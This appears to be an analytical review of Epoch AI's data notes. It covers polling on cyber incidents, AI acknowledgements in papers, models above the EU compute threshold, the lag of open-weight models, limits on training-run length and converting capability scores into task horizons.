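The task matters just as much. If respondents choose which of two pictures is AI-generated, they would be right 50% of the time by chance. If they judge one picture at a time, their score on AI-generated images means little without their score on real ones. People who call 54% of AI-generated images artificial can tell them from photographs fairly well if they call only 20% of photographs artificial, but not at all if they call 54% of photographs artificial.

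A larger experiment gave a result between Epoch's two figures. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgements from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62% of the time. The players did best with portraits and much worse with landscapes, so a comparison of old and new generators is fair only if the two sets of images show similar subjects. The players were volunteers from around the world, so their score is a poor benchmark for US adults.

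### Cyber incidents among US adults

In October 2026, Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compared polls from June and September to see whether more people had suffered cyber incidents since Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model. Epoch and the polling company Ipsos found "no detectable increase". The headline is a stronger claim than that, because a poll can miss a real increase.

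How much it can miss depends mainly on the sample. According to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the October poll in its series on AI use had 2,015 respondents from an Ipsos panel, which recruits people by randomly selected postal address. Epoch weights the answers to match the US adult population. Weighting makes a sample less informative, so Epoch calculates its margins from a smaller effective sample size:

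effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

For example, if half the respondents had a weight of 1.5 and half a weight of 0.5, a sample of 2,015 people would be about as precise as an unweighted sample of 1,610. Epoch reports 90% intervals, whereas Ipsos (2026) gives a 95% margin of error of 2.2 points for a March poll of 2,021 adults. The 90% margin for that poll would be about 1.8 points.

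A change between two polls is less certain than either result because it combines the sampling error of both. The following figures assume that each cyber poll surveyed 2,000 adults, similar to Epoch's other Ipsos polls, and weighted them equally.

| Share affected in June | Smallest significant rise (95% level) | Rise that the polls would detect four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 points | 2.8 points |
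| 20% | 2.5 points | 3.7 points |
| 50% | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |

Unequal weights like those in the example would make each of these about 12% larger. So if 10% of adults had suffered an incident by June, the share could have risen by more than a quarter, or about seven million people, with a fair chance that the polls would not detect it. The polls are good evidence against a sudden doubling, but little evidence for or against a moderate rise.

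Question wording can affect a poll's result even more than sample size. In Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), about nine in ten US adults had encountered a cyberattack or an attempted scam, but only 17% had lost money to a scam. The first question is so broad that the share answering yes can't rise much. If polls in June and September each ask about incidents from the past year, the periods they cover share nine months, so comparing the results would show little of any recent surge.

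In Epoch's own data, notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model (Emberson, 2026, *Disclosed CVEs*). This increase does not contradict the polls, because disclosed vulnerabilities are flaws that someone has found and often fixed, and many attacks on companies go unnoticed by the people whose data they expose.

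### AI in research papers

Counts of papers don't rely on people's memory, because the text can be checked. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reported that the share of mathematics preprints on arXiv, a public server for papers, that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. The count leaves out papers whose authors used AI without mentioning it. In 6% of preprints, authors credited AI with a substantial research contribution, so most of the acknowledgements were for more limited help.

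Classifying papers this way requires judgement about what counts as an acknowledgement and when a contribution is substantial, and doing it by hand is slow. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) opened every new submission in two branches of mathematics for five days in September and recorded whether it had an AI statement and what the authors disclosed. A hand count like this is a useful check on broader counts, but two branches in one week cannot represent the whole field.

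The sixfold rise in four months does not mean that six times as many mathematicians were using AI. The share of papers with an acknowledgement is the product of two others:

share acknowledging = share using AI × share of users who acknowledge it

Suppose use rose only from 40% to 50% of papers, while the share of users who acknowledged it rose from 10% to 50%. The count would still rise from 4% to 25%. These numbers are invented, but disclosure can change quickly when journals set new rules or colleagues start asking. De Bie contacted authors partly to remind them of their responsibility to report their methods, and such pressure can raise the count even if use stays the same. The count can also lag behind use if authors fear disapproval, or if AI becomes so ordinary that they no longer think to mention it.

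Abrishami (2026), in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using large language models, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated that 89% of open-access biomedical papers had an excess of words typical of language models by the end of 2025. The samples differ, and Kobak measured writing while Abrishami counted acknowledgements of any use, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most biologists who use language models do not acknowledge it.

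This also affects the comparison with AlphaFold. Biologists who base a result on a predicted protein structure have to name the tool so that others can follow the work. They have less reason to mention a chatbot that tidied their prose. Stewart and colleagues at Epoch say that writing is a common use of language models in biology, along with literature review and coding. Language models and the specialised tools are acknowledged nearly equally often, so language models are probably used much more widely.

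Estimates from vocabulary also have a weakness, because they compare how often certain words appear with how often they would have appeared without language models, and nobody has been able to observe the second frequency since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026) discusses a study that makes this point but still concludes that over half of recent astronomy papers had help from a language model, while only a tiny fraction declared it. The blogger, a journal editor, adds that in his experience authors who do declare it understate how much they used it. Epoch's counts are best read as a minimum for the use of AI in research, and their growth as the result of both wider use and greater openness.

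## How policymakers and forecasters use the notes

Epoch AI counted 107 notable mentions of its work in media and reports in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. The count covers everything Epoch publishes, including databases, long reports and newsletters. Epoch gives four examples: the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI*, a Federal Reserve note on AI competition among advanced economies, a Financial Times article, and the takeoff forecast of AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. It lists their titles and dates but not the figures they used, so the list doesn't show whether a number came from a note or a database, or whether it was quoted with its interval and caveats. The energy report and AI 2027 both appeared in April 2025, before most of today's notes existed, so a database or a long report is the more likely source for both.

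Epoch also published testimonials from ten people who answered its own survey. Most mention Epoch products other than the Data Insights. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center used the database of computing clusters for a report on German AI strategy, which he says informed talks with senior policymakers. Only Rishi Bommasani of Stanford mentions "insights", and he adds that colleagues at the AI Index use Epoch's material extensively. Three of the ten work for Coefficient Giving, Google DeepMind and Stanford, which fund Epoch or have commissioned work from it, so their praise is weak evidence of influence, though it may be sincere.

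In 2025 Epoch briefed members of the US Congress and advised the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office. This work does not show that Epoch shaped any particular rule. The notes could not have shaped the best-known compute threshold, which is in the EU AI Act, because EU governments gave the Act final approval in May 2024, a month before Epoch published the first notes.

### Counting models above the EU threshold

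Under the Act, a general-purpose model counts as a possible systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting incidents. Epoch's count of models above 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore a rough guide to how many models the rule could cover. The headline, from June 2025, was that developers had trained over 30 models at the scale of GPT-4. The 33 models behind it vary a lot in how well Epoch AI knows their training compute:

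| Epoch's assessment | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Above the line, high precision | 9 | Llama 3.1-405B, Grok-3 |
| Above the line, low precision | 14 | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus |
| Above the line, speculative | 10 | o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Probably below, but not ruled out | 22 | Kling, Seedance |

The count could range from nine models on a strict reading to 55 on a generous one. Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure. Of the 25 models that do have one, 12 are at or below 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close enough to the threshold that their true compute could fall below it, given the typical error in Epoch's benchmark-based estimates. Inflection-2.5 is one close case. Its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch still counts the model as above the threshold because it outperformed its predecessor, Inflection-2,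 for which the developer had reported 10²⁵ FLOP.

These errors matter less for the law than for outsiders trying to check compliance. The duty to notify falls on developers, who know roughly how much compute they used. The Act covers only models on the EU market, whereas Epoch counts models worldwide and included Llama 4 Behemoth while Meta was still training it.

The count is also out of date, since none of the 33 models is newer than May 2025. Epoch AI's data for a later note includes estimates above the line for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max, which were released that summer and autumn. Adding these three brings the count to 36, and the true number by the end of 2026 is probably much higher.

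Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how fast the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP will grow. It first projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then estimates the training compute of the other models relative to that run, using the proportions seen since 2010, and counts how many exceed the threshold.

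| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models in 2030 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30bn | 68 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200bn | 162 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1,000bn | 310 | about 80 | 528 |

The scenarios' counts for 2030 differ by almost a factor of nine, but even the lowest has dozens of models above a threshold that, by Epoch's estimates, only Grok-3 had crossed in early 2025. Epoch concludes that regulators will have to handle a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. This conclusion is much more reliable than any single count. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

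The projection and the note also define a model differently. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model built on it, count as one model in the projection because they share a main training run. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 count as three in the note, although Epoch thinks o1 and o3 probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Anyone comparing the two totals would first have to choose one definition.

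### How far open-weight models trail

A threshold depends on developers, who can restrict what their models do but lose most of that control once the weights are public. The lag between the best closed and open-weight models is therefore a rough measure of how long restrictions on a new capability can last.

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson estimated for Epoch AI how far the best models that can run on one gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, lag behind the best models of any size. They found that the smaller models matched the best models available 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison used two tests of knowledge and reasoning, a composite index, and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. In July 2025, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored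 75%.

Epoch warned that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. In Epoch's table, Microsoft's Phi 4, from December 2024, beat the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond by 57.5% to 54%, a lag of about six months. On LMArena, Phi 4 scored 1,258, below the 1,275 of a GPT-4 version from June 2023, a lag of more than eighteen months.

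In its review of 2025, Epoch AI inferred that any frontier capability would probably be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year", which would complicate regulatory options. The data don't support a claim about every frontier capability, because none of the four measures tests hacking or help with biological weapons, the capabilities regulators worry about most.

In their October 2026 note, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry compared models using a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

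That lag looks similar to the one for gaming cards, but the two measure different things. The 2025 note limits the size of the model and covers general ability, so it shows what someone can run at home. The 2026 note has no size limit and covers only cybersecurity. It matters more for policy, because a criminal group or a government can rent the chips to run a large model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further estimates, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, adds one from a different index, for the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro:

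| Open-weight models | Ability | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit on one gaming card | General | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| Any size | General | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Any size | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Any size | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Any size | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | December 2026 | 93 days |

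Open-weight models seem to be further behind on specialised abilities than on general ones. How large the gap looks also depends on whether it is measured in months or in ECI points. In the May 2026 note, Epoch AI puts the gap at four months, or 8 ECI points, and compares those 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, looks closer to the leading closed models in months than in points. It came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model with a higher score, but was almost 8 points behind the best closed model of the same week. The gap in months is more useful for estimating how long a capability stays restricted, and the gap in points for judging how far ahead the leaders are.

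Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. However, according to the analysis, private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can degrade performance and exaggerate the gap.

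Government testers agree with Epoch that open-weight models trail the best closed ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly weaker than the best closed US models. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. A lag of six months gives defenders a useful but short time to prepare. Models behind the frontier can also do damage. In a controlled test that Epoch published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 used published security fixes to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser before the fixes had reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000.

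### How long training runs can get

In another note, Epoch AI found that the time developers spend training frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5, based on 38 models. It expects this growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months.

The limit comes from an argument by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer who starts later can do more with each day of training. A very long run is stuck with old methods and loses to a shorter run that starts later and finishes on the same day. In the simplest version, a run of S years has to start S years before the deadline, and everything it uses is worse by a factor that grows with S:

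useful compute ∝ S × e^(−gS)

best length = 1/g

Here g is the combined yearly rate of progress on a logarithmic scale. Epoch assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and that chips deliver 1.35× more computing power per dollar each year. This gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 and a best length of 0.71 years (8.6 months), as in Epoch's table. The result depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. At 2× a year, the best length would be about a year.

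The forecast on Epoch's main site gives May 2027 as the central date for reaching the limit on training duration, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The other version, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, is on a test copy of the website. It assumes a limit of one year and gives a date of about 2029, with an interval of 2026 to 2036 in its overview but 2028 to 2030 in its analysis. With a limit of three years, the date moves to 2031. The version on the main site is better to cite because it derives its limit from measured rates of progress.

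If training runs stop getting longer, compute can grow only through more or faster chips. Epoch says longer runs have provided about a third of the growth since 2018. The rates since 2020 imply a share of about a fifth on a logarithmic scale, since run length has grown 1.4× a year and compute 5×. Without longer runs, compute growth would fall to about 3.6× a year, and after five years the largest run would be about a fifth of the size the old trend predicts. Developers could avoid the slowdown by building clusters faster or by training one model across several sites, as Google and OpenAI have done.

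*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tested the model behind the limit on past runs and found two of its assumptions to be false. The lengths of past runs were consistent with all but the shortest of the model's upper bounds, but the data did not support its account of how researchers choose a length. In a comment on the paper, an Epoch researcher defended the argument as an upper bound and agreed that other considerations affect the choice. So the nine months are better read as a length that developers have little reason to exceed than as one they will necessarily reach.

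### From capability scores to task lengths

Forecasters interested in AI's capabilities rather than its compute use often turn to the ECI. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the 10 record-setting models before reasoning models began setting the records, and another to the 13 record-setting reasoning models. The top score rose 6 points a year on the first line and has risen 14 points a year on the second, which starts with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024.

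The second line has been fairly accurate since Epoch fitted it to data from 1 September 2026. Extended to mid-November, it predicts a score of 168, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, at the top of that range. One result can't show that progress has sped up again, particularly because Epoch recalculates the index as new benchmark results arrive. GPT-5.5 Pro's score, for example, rose from 159.4 in the data for the May note to 161.7 in September.

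Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, says in a testimonial for Epoch that the project used Epoch's index, the ECI, to work out the recent rate of software progress for a new forecasting model. The original AI 2027 can't have used the index, because Epoch launched it six months after AI 2027 came out.

Other forecasts convert ECI scores into task lengths, using work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. These horizons have grown exponentially while the ECI has risen in a straight line, so each ECI point may correspond to a fixed percentage increase in the horizon.

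In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared such conversions with data that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Both ratios use the ECI scores of the models that the staff worked with. For the best model of September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

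He lists three objections from critics: the ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible. The second does little to undermine the matched ratios, which don't depend on what Anthropic's models can do. The third is more serious. If a tenth of the tasks in a company's data are impossible, a model has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than a fifth are impossible, no model can reach 80%. Impossible tasks would affect a comparison at 50% success much less.

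Measurement error in the ECI is too small to explain the gap. Epoch's intervals for recent models are about 3 points either way, which is less than three months of progress at the current rate. Even if horizons doubled every three months, a 3-point error would change the converted horizon by less than a factor of two, and Naam's smallest ratio is 33. Most of the gap must come from the conversion, or from the difference between benchmark tasks, which a computer can grade, and messier, ordinary research work.

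Epoch's own experience suggests that the second explanation matters. Mantell and Stewart describe an October 2026 test in which Epoch gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch concluded that the models could "not yet" automate the institute. The ECI is a reasonable way to compare models and to see whether benchmark progress is speeding up. For forecasting how much research AI can do unaided, company data on real tasks are a better starting point, provided the companies also report how many of the tasks were possible.
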